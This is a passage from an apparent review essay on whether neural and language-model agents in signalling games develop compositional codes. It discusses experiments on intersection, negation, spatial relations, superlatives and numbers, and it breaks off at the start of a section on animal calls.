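*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a question-and-answer game between two neural networks. The answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles (dotted or solid, for example). The questioner can't see the object but has to report two of its attributes, and only the questioner is told which two. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends one symbol and the answerer sends one back. Both then receive a reward of 1 if the two values are right and −10 otherwise.

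When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. The red filled triangle had at least two such codes, 14 31 and 40 1. With objects that were new to them, the networks succeeded only 25.6 per cent of the time. Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, exactly enough for one per attribute and one per value. Even then, the questioner encoded the whole task in its first symbol, and the answerer's second symbol meant nothing without its first. The symbols acquired stable meanings once the answerer had only four symbols and lost its memory between rounds. The questioner then used X to ask for the colour and Y to ask for the shape, and the answer 1 to a question about colour always meant blue.

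In this last code, four answer symbols cover twelve values, so 1 means blue after X but triangle after Y, and 2 means square after Y. No sets of objects can give these meanings by intersection. A blue square fits both X1 and Y2, so it would have to belong to both ⟦1⟧ and ⟦Y⟧, and would therefore also fit Y1, which means triangle. Instead, the question specifies an attribute and the answer specifies a value of it, much like "size" and "most" in Steinert-Threlkeld's Extremity Game. Intersection does work if the symbols apply to pairs of an object and the attribute under discussion. Kottur and colleagues tested whether each symbol had a stable meaning and whether the networks could handle new objects, but neither test distinguishes intersection over such pairs from the question-and-answer description.

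Chaabouni and colleagues removed the dialogue and used objects with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The sender described each object in three to eight symbols. The receiver had to identify the value of every attribute and was trained to reduce its average error across them. They withheld a tenth of the combinations from training and examined only pairs of networks that got more than 99.9 per cent of the training objects right.

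In large worlds, these networks handled new combinations almost perfectly. The rank correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86. The effect remained when the number of training examples was fixed, so the networks benefited from variety as well as from any extra practice. Kottur and colleagues' low score may therefore be due more to their using a world of 64 objects than to a general limitation of networks.

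However, the codes that generalised were not reliably more compositional. Accuracy on new combinations correlated significantly with at least one of three measures of compositionality in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values, codes that scored above 98 per cent on new combinations had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. Compositionality did seem to be enough for generalisation, at least when each position had its own attribute. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 per cent scored above 80 per cent on new combinations.

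The count of 4 in 141 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Chaabouni and colleagues usually ran each setting ten times, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at their 1 per cent threshold, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The wide range of scores in the larger setting is more convincing, because it shows directly that codes with almost no positional structure can generalise.

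Kharitonov and Baroni had used hand-made codes to show how this could happen. When the task suited an entangled code, receivers generalised from it as well as from a plain one. They suggested that researchers might give up compositionality as a goal and aim directly for fast learning, easy transmission and generalisation.

This dispute is entirely about naive compositionality. Chaabouni and colleagues' game has a fixed set of objects, messages of fixed length and a receiver that must identify the object. Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem therefore covers every perfect code in the game, however entangled. Even the codes they call non-compositional are intersective. They could not have found a word like "not" with this game or these measures.

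### Structure behind the variation

Henry Conklin and Kenny Smith replied in 2023 that compositional codes may have been emerging all along, but with too much variation for the usual measures to detect. People can generalise with human languages even though those languages vary a great deal, so variation in an invented code needn't count against its compositionality. Their argument also appears as a chapter of *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025).

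A small change to the tidy code for four coloured shapes shows the problem. The code uses *a* for blue, *b* for red, *c* for circle and *d* for square. If the sender replaces *a* with a synonym, *e*, before the word for square, as English speakers say "a pear" but "an apple", the messages become *ac*, *ed*, *bc* and *bd*. Few people would call this code less compositional, but its topographic similarity falls from 1 to 0.71 and its positional disentanglement from 1 to 0.67.

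Networks have plenty of room for such synonyms. In worlds large enough for them to generalise, Chaabouni and colleagues' networks needed, on average, about six times as many possible messages as objects before they could learn the game.

Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, accept the reply and attribute the missing correlation between structure and generalisation to a flaw in topographic similarity. The flaw is real, but it can't fully explain the missing correlation, because Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code supports generalisation without having any synonyms. Correcting for variation can reveal two words for blue, but it can't detect function words, which change what a word like "blue" contributes.

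### Passing a code to new learners

People seem to need compositional codes to generalise. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, compare experiments on people with experiments on neural networks and find that both learn compositional codes more easily than other codes. This ease of learning is the basis of iterated learning, in which each generation learns the code from the one before.

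Suppose a learner hears the tidy code's names for every coloured shape except the red square. The learner will probably call it *bd*, even if the previous generation used an unrelated word. The next learner then hears *bd*. Learners can rebuild a regular word from its parts, but an irregular word survives only if each new learner hears it. Regularity can therefore accumulate without anyone intending it.

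In Kirby and colleagues' 2015 account, a language becomes compositional when it is under pressure both to be simple and to distinguish different things, because a compositional code can distinguish many things and still be short to describe. Under pressure only to be simple, the language collapses into one message for everything, which is the easiest code to learn. It stays holistic if the only pressure is to distinguish different things.

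Experiments with people support this account. Kirby and colleagues found in 2008 that artificial languages became easier to learn as they passed from one participant to the next, and Galke and colleagues cite several later studies with the same result. In a more direct test, Limor Raviv and colleagues reported in 2021 that adults learned languages faster and better when the languages were more compositional. The adults also generalised such languages in the same ways as people they had never talked to, which helps strangers communicate.

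Researchers usually imitate a new generation of networks by resetting the weights of one or both players. Galke and Raviv consider this the most reliable way to get compositional codes. But a reset network usually sees as many examples as its predecessor did, so the pressure toward compositionality comes from having to learn the code quickly, or from some other restriction, rather than from words missing from its examples.

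*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* builds both pressures into the training. The sender describes a picture that varies in six ways, such as the colour of the wall and the shape of an object, and the receiver redraws it. The method has three parts:

- The receiver has to attempt a drawing after every symbol, so the sender gains by putting useful information early in the message.
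- Each new sender learns to make the old receiver produce the same final drawing, but it doesn't have to copy the old messages.
- An extra term in the training rewards new senders for using very different messages for different pictures.

With all three parts, topographic similarity rose from 0.244 to 0.292, and the number of symbols the receiver needed fell from ten to seven. On a second set of pictures, of a robot arm, topographic similarity rose only from 0.133 to 0.153. These gains are larger than the variation between runs, but small for a method designed around the leading theory of how structure arises.

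The pictures and the measure could have revealed only intersection. When attributes vary independently, a code with one word for each value already has a very short description, and adding "not" would shorten it only if the learner could recognise opposites. A stronger preference for simplicity therefore pushes the code towards one word per value but does not push it further.

### Noise and partial credit

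Kuciński and colleagues proved that random errors in transmission can also favour tidy codes. Suppose each of the message's two symbols has a probability ε of changing into the other symbol that can occur in its position. In the tidy code, each wrong symbol makes the receiver get one of the object's two attributes wrong, so the expected number of wrong attributes is 2ε.

In the swapped code, the red circle is *bd* and the red square is *bc*. The message *ac*, for the blue circle, can go wrong in three ways:

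- If only the first symbol changes, the receiver gets *bc*, the red square, and both attributes are wrong.
- If only the second changes, it gets *ad*, the blue square, and one attribute is wrong.
- If both change, it gets *bd*, the red circle, and one attribute is wrong.

The expected number of mistakes is therefore

2ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) + ε² = 3ε − 2ε²

and it is the same for the other three objects. With an error rate of 10 per cent, this makes 0.28 mistakes per message, compared with 0.20 for the tidy code. The tidy code is better whenever ε is below one half, which is also the limit that the general theorem gives for two symbols.

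Noise has this effect only because the reward counts attributes separately. If players earned a reward only for getting the whole object right, the two codes would do equally well, since either message arrives intact with probability (1 − ε)². The designer has therefore already built the importance of colour and shape into the reward. Kuciński and colleagues prove that learners can't work this out from the objects alone when all combinations are equally common, because rearranging the combinations leaves the data unchanged. When they scrambled the attributes that the receiver had to report, the networks developed codes that were tidy for the scrambled attributes but not for colour and shape.

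In the main experiment by Kuciński and colleagues, networks used two-symbol messages to describe pictures of objects in four colours and four shapes. Average topographic similarity over 100 runs rose from 0.79 without noise to 0.87 at a noise level of 0.1, then fell at higher levels. Accuracy dropped as noise increased. The networks also did poorly on new combinations until they had practised briefly with them. Kuciński and colleagues list non-trivial compositionality as a topic for later work; their game, with two symbols for two attributes, did not require it.

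### Memory, turn-taking and larger groups

Modern networks have enough parameters to memorise an arbitrary message for every object, and even the habits of every partner. Galke and colleagues suspect that this is why networks generalise without compositional codes. People can't memorise this much, so they have to reuse parts of messages. Galke and colleagues propose giving networks too little capacity to store a separate message for each meaning from each partner. Kottur and colleagues' experiment fits this idea because symbols became stable when the answerer lost its memory, but its vocabulary shrank at the same time.

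A second difference is that people take turns speaking and listening. Anyone who understands a sentence can usually also say it, but a sender network only produces messages and a receiver only interprets them. Of fifteen experiments that Galke and colleagues list, only one has agents that alternate between the two roles. Galke and colleagues suggest having each agent use some of the same weights for both.

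Memory may also explain why larger groups of people develop more systematic languages. Each person's private words are harder to remember in a group of eight than in a group of four, so everyone benefits from a transparent system. Galke and colleagues report a similar effect in networks that exchanged continuous values, but larger groups alone did not produce it in networks that sent discrete symbols. Mathieu Rita and colleagues partly recovered the effect in 2022 by making some networks learn faster than others, and Galke and Raviv report that having networks alternate between speaking and listening can also restore it.

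None of these proposals adds to what agents communicate about. A network that can't store 64 separate names benefits from reusing a word for blue, but it still only has to identify objects by their attributes.

### Four agents and a ball on a ramp

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) reports that adding agents had a much stronger effect. The agents watch simulated videos of balls that slide down a ramp and bounce. Each ball has one of five levels of elasticity and one of five levels of friction, neither of which shows in a still picture. Senders describe two balls, and a receiver must decide which is more elastic and which has more friction.

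In the basic version, each ball has one sender, which sends two symbols. In the larger versions, three or four agents split the footage of a ball, and each sends two symbols about its part. Kaszyński counts a code as compositional if its positional disentanglement is above 0.4.

| Condition | Symbols per ball | Runs with a compositional code | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 54% | 76.7% |
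| Two agents, longer messages | 4 | 35% | 87.1% |
| Three agents | 6 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Four agents | 8 | 100% | 98.3% |

The first and last rows cover 80 runs each, so all 80 runs with four agents produced compositional codes. The result didn't depend on which agent saw which part of the video, because random frames worked as well. Iterated learning also helped. Without it, and without training each sender with several receivers, only 20 per cent of two-agent runs were compositional.

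Kaszyński concludes that the number of agents matters, rather than the number of symbols, and treats the second row as a control with the same bandwidth as four agents. But four agents send eight symbols about each ball, twice as many as in that control, so the right comparison would have been a single sender with eight symbols. The drop from 54 to 35 per cent still suggests that extra symbols alone don't help.

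There is good evidence that receivers used the parts of these messages. Kaszyński froze a sender with a compositional code and trained a new receiver to judge whether one ball's elasticity was greater than the other ball's friction. Accuracy on new combinations was 93.8 per cent. Deleting either of the two relevant symbols reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while deleting either of the other two reduced it by less than 3. The replacement test in Barrett's game called for this kind of intervention, and these receivers pass it.

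In another test, new receivers had to name a ball's level of elasticity from one message. They were right 23 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Kaszyński infers that the messages carry comparisons between balls rather than absolute values.

That can't be literally true, because each sender sees only one ball and can't compare it with the other. Kaszyński's figures are also evidence against it. In the compositional codes, the mutual information between one symbol and elasticity was 1.08. Even if this is in bits, the smaller of the two usual units, only log₂ 5 − 1.08 = 1.24 bits of uncertainty about elasticity remain. Someone who knew such a code could then name the right level at least 2^−1.24, or 42 per cent, of the time. The receivers in the failed test heard a different sender, but its code was also compositional, with a positional disentanglement of 0.92. They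 more likely failed to learn the task than lacked the information.

Although the game involves a relation between balls, "more elastic than", the agents never need a word for "more" because the receiver has a built-in output for each comparison. Each message describes one ball by two properties, and positional disentanglement measures only how well the symbols separate those properties.

### Teaching concepts before phrases

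The tidiest codes come from *CtD* ("composition through decomposition"), whose networks learn concepts one at a time before combining them. In the first stage, the sender sees at least two objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and averages its representations of them, which preserves what they have in common. It then finds the entries nearest to that average in a codebook, a list of learned vectors that serve as words. In the second stage, the sender uses the same codebook to describe combinations such as "blue triangle".

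On artificial objects with five attributes, networks that went through both stages reached perfect accuracy and a perfect score on Concept-Best-Matching, which pairs invented words with human concepts. Networks that skipped the first stage scored 0.25 on both. On pictures of coloured shapes, accuracy was 0.99 with the first stage and 0.26 without it. Networks that had learned only single concepts could already describe new combinations, with an accuracy of 1.00 for the artificial objects and 0.81 for the pictures. When the first stage showed one object at a time instead of two, compositionality fell almost to chance.

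These results show that a game with one target leaves much undecided. A blue circle next to a blue square hints that blue is a separate concept in a way that a blue circle alone doesn't. But the experimenters chose which property the objects in each lesson shared. They also gave the codebook as many words as there were concepts and made messages as long as the phrases they had to express. *CtD* acknowledges that its method assumes a basic set of concepts and leaves open how a sender might find one without help.

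Every phrase in these experiments is a conjunction. The sender has no opportunity to learn negation, because it never sees a lesson where, for example, the only thing the objects share is that they are not blue. A perfect score therefore means only that each word matches one of the listed properties.

### Players that already know a language

In the games that researchers have tried, large language models have mostly invented lists without function words, even though they know a human language that has them.

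Talebirad and colleagues gave two copies of a model different kinds of memory and varied the number of possible messages for their eight objects. The most reliable players kept a private notebook and had 25 possible messages, and they were right 87 per cent of the time in the last fifty rounds. With exactly eight messages, they were right only 54 per cent of the time. Early on, the players sometimes used the same message for two objects, and without spare messages they rarely agreed on a repair. The tight limit on messages mostly prevented agreement, although many researchers expected such a limit to encourage structure.

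In one run, the sender's notebook listed A for red, B for small, C for blue, D for circle and E for square, with a rule to send colour and shape and add size only if needed. This is a small intersective language. The receiver kept a list of whole messages instead, but the two still succeeded 88 per cent of the time because the receiver had only four candidates to choose from. Talebirad and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Tom Kouwenhoven and colleagues, in which an initially holistic code became more structured as language models passed it down generations.

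*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* paired two different models and had a third rewrite each player's prompt based on past successes and failures. Each object was a string of four letters from an alphabet of eight, and each message was a string of twelve symbols of two kinds. The players came to encode each letter with three symbols. They identified 90.6 per cent of new objects from among eight candidates, compared with 58.9 per cent for a receiver that only detected repeated letters.

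A second game made this solution impossible. Its objects had three letters from an alphabet of six, so three symbols per letter would take nine symbols, and messages had only eight. In the runs that succeeded, the players treated each object as a number in base six and wrote the number in binary. The object *kbq*, for example, had the digits 3, 5 and 4, which make

3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142

or 10001110 in binary. Even a perfect code of this kind scores only 0.329 on positional disentanglement, although it follows a strict rule.

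The rule uses arithmetic, but the code is still intersective. Each object has its own eight-symbol message, so the theorem applies. Each symbol in a message picks out a set of objects, and the eight sets have exactly one object in common. The last symbol shows whether the third digit is odd, because 36 and 6 are both even. The first symbol shows whether the number is at least 128, and nobody would have a word for the set of objects that meet that condition.

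The players didn't have to discover numerals, since the models had already learned binary and place value. Each player's starting prompt also included an instruction to begin with a rule "stated compactly enough to reuse verbatim", which strongly favours a systematic code. The models could have expressed "not" or "most", but they had no reason to in a game about strings of letters.

### A difference of degree

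Iterated learning, noise, memory limits and larger groups all affect which successful code the agents end up with, but they mostly change how compositional the code is rather than the kind of composition it uses. When the target is a complete list of attribute values, a word like "not" is of little use. In a world with four colours, "not blue" leaves three possibilities, so the sender has to say more, whereas the name of the colour would be enough. A noisy channel or a small memory gives the agents even less reason to use the longer description.

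The partial exception is Kottur and colleagues' last code, in which the same symbol means blue after one question and triangle after another. A small vocabulary and a lack of memory affected how those symbols combined, but only because the agents had to communicate which attribute the questioner wanted to know as well as describe the object. Pressure to reuse symbols might therefore lead to richer composition in games whose situations have more structure than a list of attributes.

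## Syntax, relations and sets in the codes of artificial agents

Agents that describe objects with only a few attributes have little reason to invent grammar. Some researchers have searched these agents' codes for syntax anyway. Others have had agents talk about sets, spatial relations or numbers instead, which people describe with words like "not", "above" and "three".

### Searching messages for a grammar

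*The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that computational linguists use to infer a grammar from raw text on codes that pairs of networks developed while playing a referential game. The game used small pictures, each showing an object in one of three shapes, three colours and two sizes. The sender could use up to 3, 5 or 10 symbols per message, from a vocabulary of 6, 13 or 27. Every pair succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

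To find a grammar, a parser first groups neighbouring symbols into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. A second program gives every phrase its own label, then merges labels to reduce the combined length of the grammar and the messages encoded with it. In English, for example, "the cat" and "a dog" occur in the same places, so giving them one label saves space. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the method with two parsers on artificial languages with simple word classes, and the better parser recovered the classes.

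A useful grammar has to accept new messages from the same code and reject random strings:

| Longest message | Vocabulary | New messages accepted | Random strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 5 symbols | 6, 13 or 27 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 symbols | 6 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 symbols | 13 | 98% | 3% |
| 10 symbols | 27 | 96% | 1% |

The grammars for the short codes accepted any string. In the smallest code there was little to exclude, since six symbols in three positions make 216 strings and one sender used 181 of them. This can't explain the result for larger vocabularies, because 27 symbols make 19,683 strings of length three and no sender used more than 663 of them.

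The longer codes did have some structure, which depended on symbol order. Grammars for the 13-symbol codes needed about 79 basic phrase patterns, compared with 137 when van der Wal and colleagues shuffled the symbols. This needn't mean the codes had syntax in the usual sense, because repeating a symbol several times in a row would also make messages more regular than shuffled ones.

Nearly all the word classes in these grammars had only one member. A class like "noun" is useful because it groups many words that can take one another's place. Among the three codes with 27 symbols and long messages, the better parser found a class of three symbols in one, a class of two in another and none in the third. The grammars also had almost no recursive rules, which let a phrase contain another phrase of the same type, as "the dog that chased the cat" contains "the cat".

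Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the symbols may be more like letters than words. The messages are also far too numerous to resemble a vocabulary. One sender used 10,598 different messages for only 18 kinds of object, an average of nearly 600 per kind. Much of this variation presumably reflects details that didn't matter in the game, such as the object's position in the picture.

If the symbols in a message work like letters, researchers first have to find the words. The linguist Zellig Harris observed in 1955 that the number of letters that can come next tends to rise at the end of an English word. After "elephan" the next letter is almost certainly "t", but after "elephant" a new word can begin with nearly any letter. Researchers have used this pattern to divide invented messages into segments. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) warns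 that these segments may not mean anything, since we wouldn't expect to find meaningful words in random strings. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* also tries byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins a frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one unit. Both methods ignore what the messages are about, so they can't identify which segment means "blue" or "not".

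In *Categorial Grammar Induction as a Compositionality Measure for Emergent Languages*, Ueda, Ishii and colleagues proposed categorial grammar induction, which does use the meanings. It gives each word a category that specifies what the word combines with. "Circle" might have the category N, for noun, and "not" the category N/N, which means it takes a noun on its right and forms a larger noun phrase. Often more than one derivation gives the right meaning for a message, and Peters and colleagues explain that a statistical model then selects the most likely one.

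Ueda and colleagues derive two compositionality scores from these grammars. Both correlate with topographic similarity, but the grammars contain more information than either score. The method could find a word for "not" only if some of the meanings it received included negation, and meanings that give just an object's colour and shape do not include it.

### Recursion in symbolic models

Recursive syntax did arise in older simulations whose agents used explicit rules or stored phrases instead of neural networks. In Simon Kirby's 2002 model, agents may have to express simple propositions, such as loves(John, Mary), or propositions that contain others, such as says(Pete, loves(John, Mary)). An agent that has no way to express a meaning invents a random string for it. The next learner receives some of these strings with their meanings. If two strings share a substring and part of their meaning,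 the learner replaces their separate rules with a more general one.

Kirby combined this procedure with iterated learning. Over the generations, the languages developed separate words for people and actions, and a rule for putting one sentence inside another, so that a few rules covered an unlimited number of meanings.

This is more than intersection. "Pete says that John loves Mary" can be true when John doesn't love Mary, so it doesn't pick out a subset of the situations in which he does. But Kirby had built much of this into the model. The meanings were already nested, and learners received them along with the strings. The rule format let learners insert one meaning into a slot in another, and the learning procedure searched for rules of that kind. The simulation itself produced the division into words, their order and the use of one rule for both main and embedded sentences.

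In John Batali's model from the same year, agents store whole phrases with their meanings instead of general rules of this kind, and they can take the phrases apart and recombine them. The phrases compete, and those that are useful in communication spread. These agents developed shared recursive grammars too, but Batali also supplied structured meanings and operations for combining phrases.

*Usage-based learning of grammatical categories* (2022) describes a more recent symbolic model in which ten agents talk about geometric figures. Communication became fully successful after about 100 games per agent, and the agents settled on a single category for each word. The agents start with the ability to build grammatical constructions and networks of categories, so the model explains how a population comes to share categories but not how that ability arises.

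The networks that van der Wal and colleagues studied had only a shape, a colour and a size to describe, so a sentence inside a sentence would have had no use. This contrast therefore doesn't show that neural networks can't develop recursion.

### Talking about sets

*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) describes games in which a teacher network communicates a concept to a student network. The teacher sees ten target pictures that fit the concept and ten that don't, and the student has to sort pictures using the teacher's message. The 312 concepts combine five shapes and six colours with "and", "or" and "not", as in "red triangle", "not red" and "blue or rectangle". The whole message can therefore be "not red", which would seldom be enough to identify the target in a game about single objects. In the set game both players see the same pictures, while in the concept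 game the student sees different examples of the same concept.

These games require the agents to communicate meanings that intersection can't produce from words for colours and shapes. No object in the pictures is both red and blue, so the intersection of ⟦red⟧ and ⟦blue⟧ is empty, but "red or blue" applies to many objects. However, the agents can avoid combining words by learning a separate message for each concept. With 14 symbols and up to five positions, they had 537,824 full-length messages for 312 concepts.

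Mu and Goodman compared these games with an ordinary game about single objects. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. The last column, adjusted mutual information, measures how well messages and concepts predict one another:

| Game | Accuracy, familiar concepts | Accuracy, new concepts | Adjusted mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Set | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
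| Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |

The codes for sets were much more consistent. In the concept game, the teacher's usual message for red triangles was *deeee*, while in the single-object game it sent many messages for different red triangles. Agents trained on single objects also scored only 50 to 56 per cent when communicating about sets of the same kinds of object. Their original messages had probably described details of particular pictures instead of colours and shapes.

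To find out whether the codes had anything like "and", "or" and "not", Mu and Goodman tried to learn the operations from the messages. They first trained small networks to imitate the teacher's messages for simple concepts such as "yellow" and "triangle". They then trained another network to convert a message for "yellow" and a message for "triangle" into one for "yellow and triangle", and did the same for the other operations. Finally, they used these networks to construct messages for conjunctions and disjunctions that they had withheld, and gave the messages to the student:

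| Source of the message | Student's accuracy, set game | Student's accuracy, concept game |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86% | 84% |
| Learned operations | 65% | 70% |
| Teacher's message for a similar concept | 56% | 56% |
| Random message from the teacher | 50% | 50% |

The constructed messages kept 59 per cent of the teacher's advantage over chance in the concept game and 42 per cent in the set game. The messages for compound concepts were therefore related to the messages for their parts in a partly regular way, but the relation was hard to interpret. One teacher's message for "yellow and triangle" combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green and triangle" contained symbols from its message for "green" and none from its message for "triangle".

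The learned operations can be any transformation of one message into another, so they can work even if the code has no words for them. Mu and Goodman also withheld only conjunctions and disjunctions, some of which may have had negated parts. They didn't test whether a network that had learned to form "not red" and "not blue" could form "not green".

### A word for "not"

*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm that finds morphemes, the smallest parts of messages that have a meaning. For every short string of symbols and every combination of concepts, the algorithm calculates how much the presence of one reveals about the presence of the other. It records the highest-scoring pair, deletes that pair from the messages and meanings where it occurs, and repeats with what remains.

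Boldt and Mortensen applied this to a version of Mu and Goodman's games with 32 symbols and messages of up to eight. In the concept game, the two highest-ranked entries were strings for "not grey" and "not blue". The table compares the first string that the algorithm found for each of four colours with the first it found for the colour's negation:

| Colour | String for the colour | String for "not" and the colour |
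|---|---|---|
| blue | 3 31 3 | 7 7 |
| yellow | 12 28 | 4 5 |
| red | 5 28 | 6 6 |
| grey | 28 3 | 3 6 |

If the code had a general word for "not", the strings in the last column should have something in common, but no symbol occurs in all four. Only the string for "not grey" shares a symbol with the string for the colour it negates. The algorithm found several strings for "not" alone, but ranked them much lower. The code therefore seems to represent "blue" and "not blue" mostly as separate concepts.

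The algorithm can find a separate word for negation when there is one. When Boldt and Mortensen gave it English sentences with German translations, the pairing of "not" with *nicht* was its third entry. It is less reliable for codes in which one string expresses several concepts, and it can make mistakes because it never revises earlier choices. It also treats a meaning as an unordered set of concepts. "Not red or blue" and "red or not blue" both become the set of "not", "red", "or" and "blue", so the algorithm can't determine which colour "not" applies to.

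The design of the student may explain why "not" has no word of its own. In Mu and Goodman's game, the student turns the message into a list of numbers, does the same for each picture and measures how well the two match. A message for "not blue" only has to produce numbers that match the pictures without blue objects, so the student never has to interpret "blue" first and then reverse the result. It is also easy to learn a separate message for each negation, because there are only eleven colours and shapes to negate.

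### Relations in space

Spatial relations pose a similar problem for intersection. Something above a circle usually isn't a circle, so we can't find the things above a circle by intersecting ⟦circle⟧ with another set.

*TexRel* (Perkins, 2021) is a set of pictures for games about such relations. All the objects are squares that differ in colour and texture. A description such as "a red dotted square above a blue striped square" has five attributes, two for each object and one for the relation, which is either "above" or "right of". The sender sees pictures that fit the description and pictures that don't, and the receiver has to classify new ones.

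When the networks had to choose definite symbols, they were right 67 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 63 per cent with new ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Topographic similarity was 0.08 and 0.15 respectively. When two examples with familiar objects received the same message, they had the same description only 3 per cent of the time, so the senders were using each message for many different descriptions.

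The networks could handle the relations when Perkins gave them a language. One kind of sender learned to produce ready-made descriptions with 99 per cent accuracy, and one kind of receiver learned to interpret them perfectly. When these two kinds of network had to invent a code together, their accuracy was 63 per cent. The main difficulty therefore seems to be agreeing on a code.

Even a much higher score wouldn't show that the agents had a word for "above". Perkins made each wrong picture by changing one attribute of a right one. If all five attributes change equally often, a receiver that knew both objects but ignored the relation would misjudge one in five of the wrong pictures and none of the right ones, and so score 90 per cent. No wrong picture simply swaps the two objects, because a swap changes at least two attributes. The game therefore doesn't test whether agents can distinguish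 "red above blue" from "blue above red", which is the spatial version of the problem with Brutus and Caesar.

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, report better results from a game in which agents must refer to parts of what they observe by their position relative to other parts. The agents were right more than 90 per cent of the time, using both compositional and non-compositional messages. The researchers also worked out a dictionary for the code and used parts of it to write their own messages to the receiver, which interpreted them correctly more than 78 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the code.

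A compositional message about position can still be intersective. Suppose one signal means "the target is to the left of the landmark" and another means "the landmark is a circle". Each applies to a fixed set of situations, and the two sets can intersect. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents avoided the need for grammar in the same way, by using words that already included a role. There would be stronger evidence that one part modifies another if agents used the same word for "circle" for both targets and landmarks.

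### Superlatives as single words

Agents can also learn a meaning that depends on comparison without building it from parts. Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *On the Spontaneous Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals*, used the Extremity Game, in which the target has the highest or lowest value on some scale. Their objects varied on five scales, so there were ten meanings, such as "largest" and "darkest". Each message was a point on a plane instead of a sequence of symbols.

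In one condition, the receiver saw a completely different set of ten objects from the sender. Describing the sender's target was useless, so the message had to convey something like "pick the largest". The networks still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The messages formed ten separate clusters, one for each meaning, although nothing in the design required the agents to use a fixed set of words.

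Lan and colleagues then tested whether the clusters had parts. If "most" and "least" make the same contribution on every scale, it should be possible to calculate the message for "largest" from three others:

M(largest) = M(smallest) + M(darkest) − M(lightest)

Here "darkest" and "lightest" are the high and low ends of a darkness scale. Such a code would fit in a plane, since the five messages for "most" could be the five for "least", all shifted by the same amount. But when the receiver got calculated messages, its success rate fell to 12 per cent.

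Addition may be too simple a rule, so Lan and colleagues also trained a network to predict the fourth message from the other three. They trained it on four of the scales and tested it on the fifth, and the receiver succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. This second test is weaker evidence against compositionality, because four scales give a network few examples to learn a general rule from. Still, the agents appear to have had ten unrelated words. Each word required a comparison, but no part of a message meant "most".

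### Numbers

The newest of these tests, in *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026), concerns counting. A speaker sees a picture of objects, alone or in rows and columns, and sends up to eight characters chosen from A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and \*. The listener must then find the right picture among several candidates. After practice, the players face new kinds of object and new numbers.

Cooper and Cooper compared ten pairs of people with networks that compress a picture into eight-character messages and reconstruct it. The best network was the one with the highest overall score in the test:

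| Questions in the test | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 72% |
| With a new kind of object | 84% | 56% |
| With a new number | 73% | 69% |
| With both | 69% | 38% |

People had a large advantage with new kinds of object but hardly any with new numbers alone. The published percentages for new numbers fit 19 and 18 correct answers out of 26. The comparison is also weak evidence about inventing numbers, because the people already knew arithmetic and each pair included someone with a technical background.

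Some messages about numbers need only intersection. "Three circles" applies to groups that have three members and consist of circles. *2\*3* also needs only intersection if it describes an array with two rows and three columns. It would need a different rule if it could also describe six scattered objects, because a group of six is neither a group of two nor a group of three. Cooper and Cooper acknowledge that their test doesn't directly assess compositional reasoning and that comparing pictures pixel by pixel might work well. They present it as a challenge for future models, so the low scores of these simple networks don't show what more capable learners could do.

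### Whether the claim about most models still holds

Korbak and colleagues made their claim about the "vast majority" of models in 2020. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews roughly ten years of research with neural agents and lists 34 main studies. Agents in 31 of them played a referential or reconstruction game, sometimes over several turns. The other three studies used interactive environments. One of the three was by Mordatch and Abbeel, whose agents combined their words by intersection.

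The type of game doesn't show what kind of composition the agents used. The 31 studies include the Extremity Game and Mu and Goodman's games about sets, both of which call for more than a list of attributes. But Bailey and colleagues say that the field relies on small models and simple environments, and that invented languages usually have much simpler grammars than human languages. It therefore still seems right in 2026 that most models produce only the simplest form of compositionality.

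Since 2020, researchers have tried more games in which words like "not" and "above" would be useful. The results suggest that usefulness isn't enough to make agents develop such words, because they can learn separate messages for "blue" and "not blue", or for "largest" and "smallest". A game that favours a general word for "not" would probably need more concepts than agents can memorise, and a test in which agents have to negate a word they have never negated before.

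Bailey and colleagues call for larger models and more complex things for agents to talk about. Larger models alone would still give agents in standard signalling games no reason to go beyond intersection. They also recommend topographic similarity and generalisation as the field's standard measures, with new versions of topographic similarity that allow for synonyms and free word order. These versions still wouldn't detect function words.

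## Animal calls and the dispute over what to explain

Korbak and colleagues complain that simulations explain too simple a kind of compositionality. LaCroix goes further and argues that people who study the origins of language shouldn't try to explain compositionality at all. His argument, made in 2019, depends partly on how animals use calls, and field researchers have learned much more about that since then.

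### LaCroix's case

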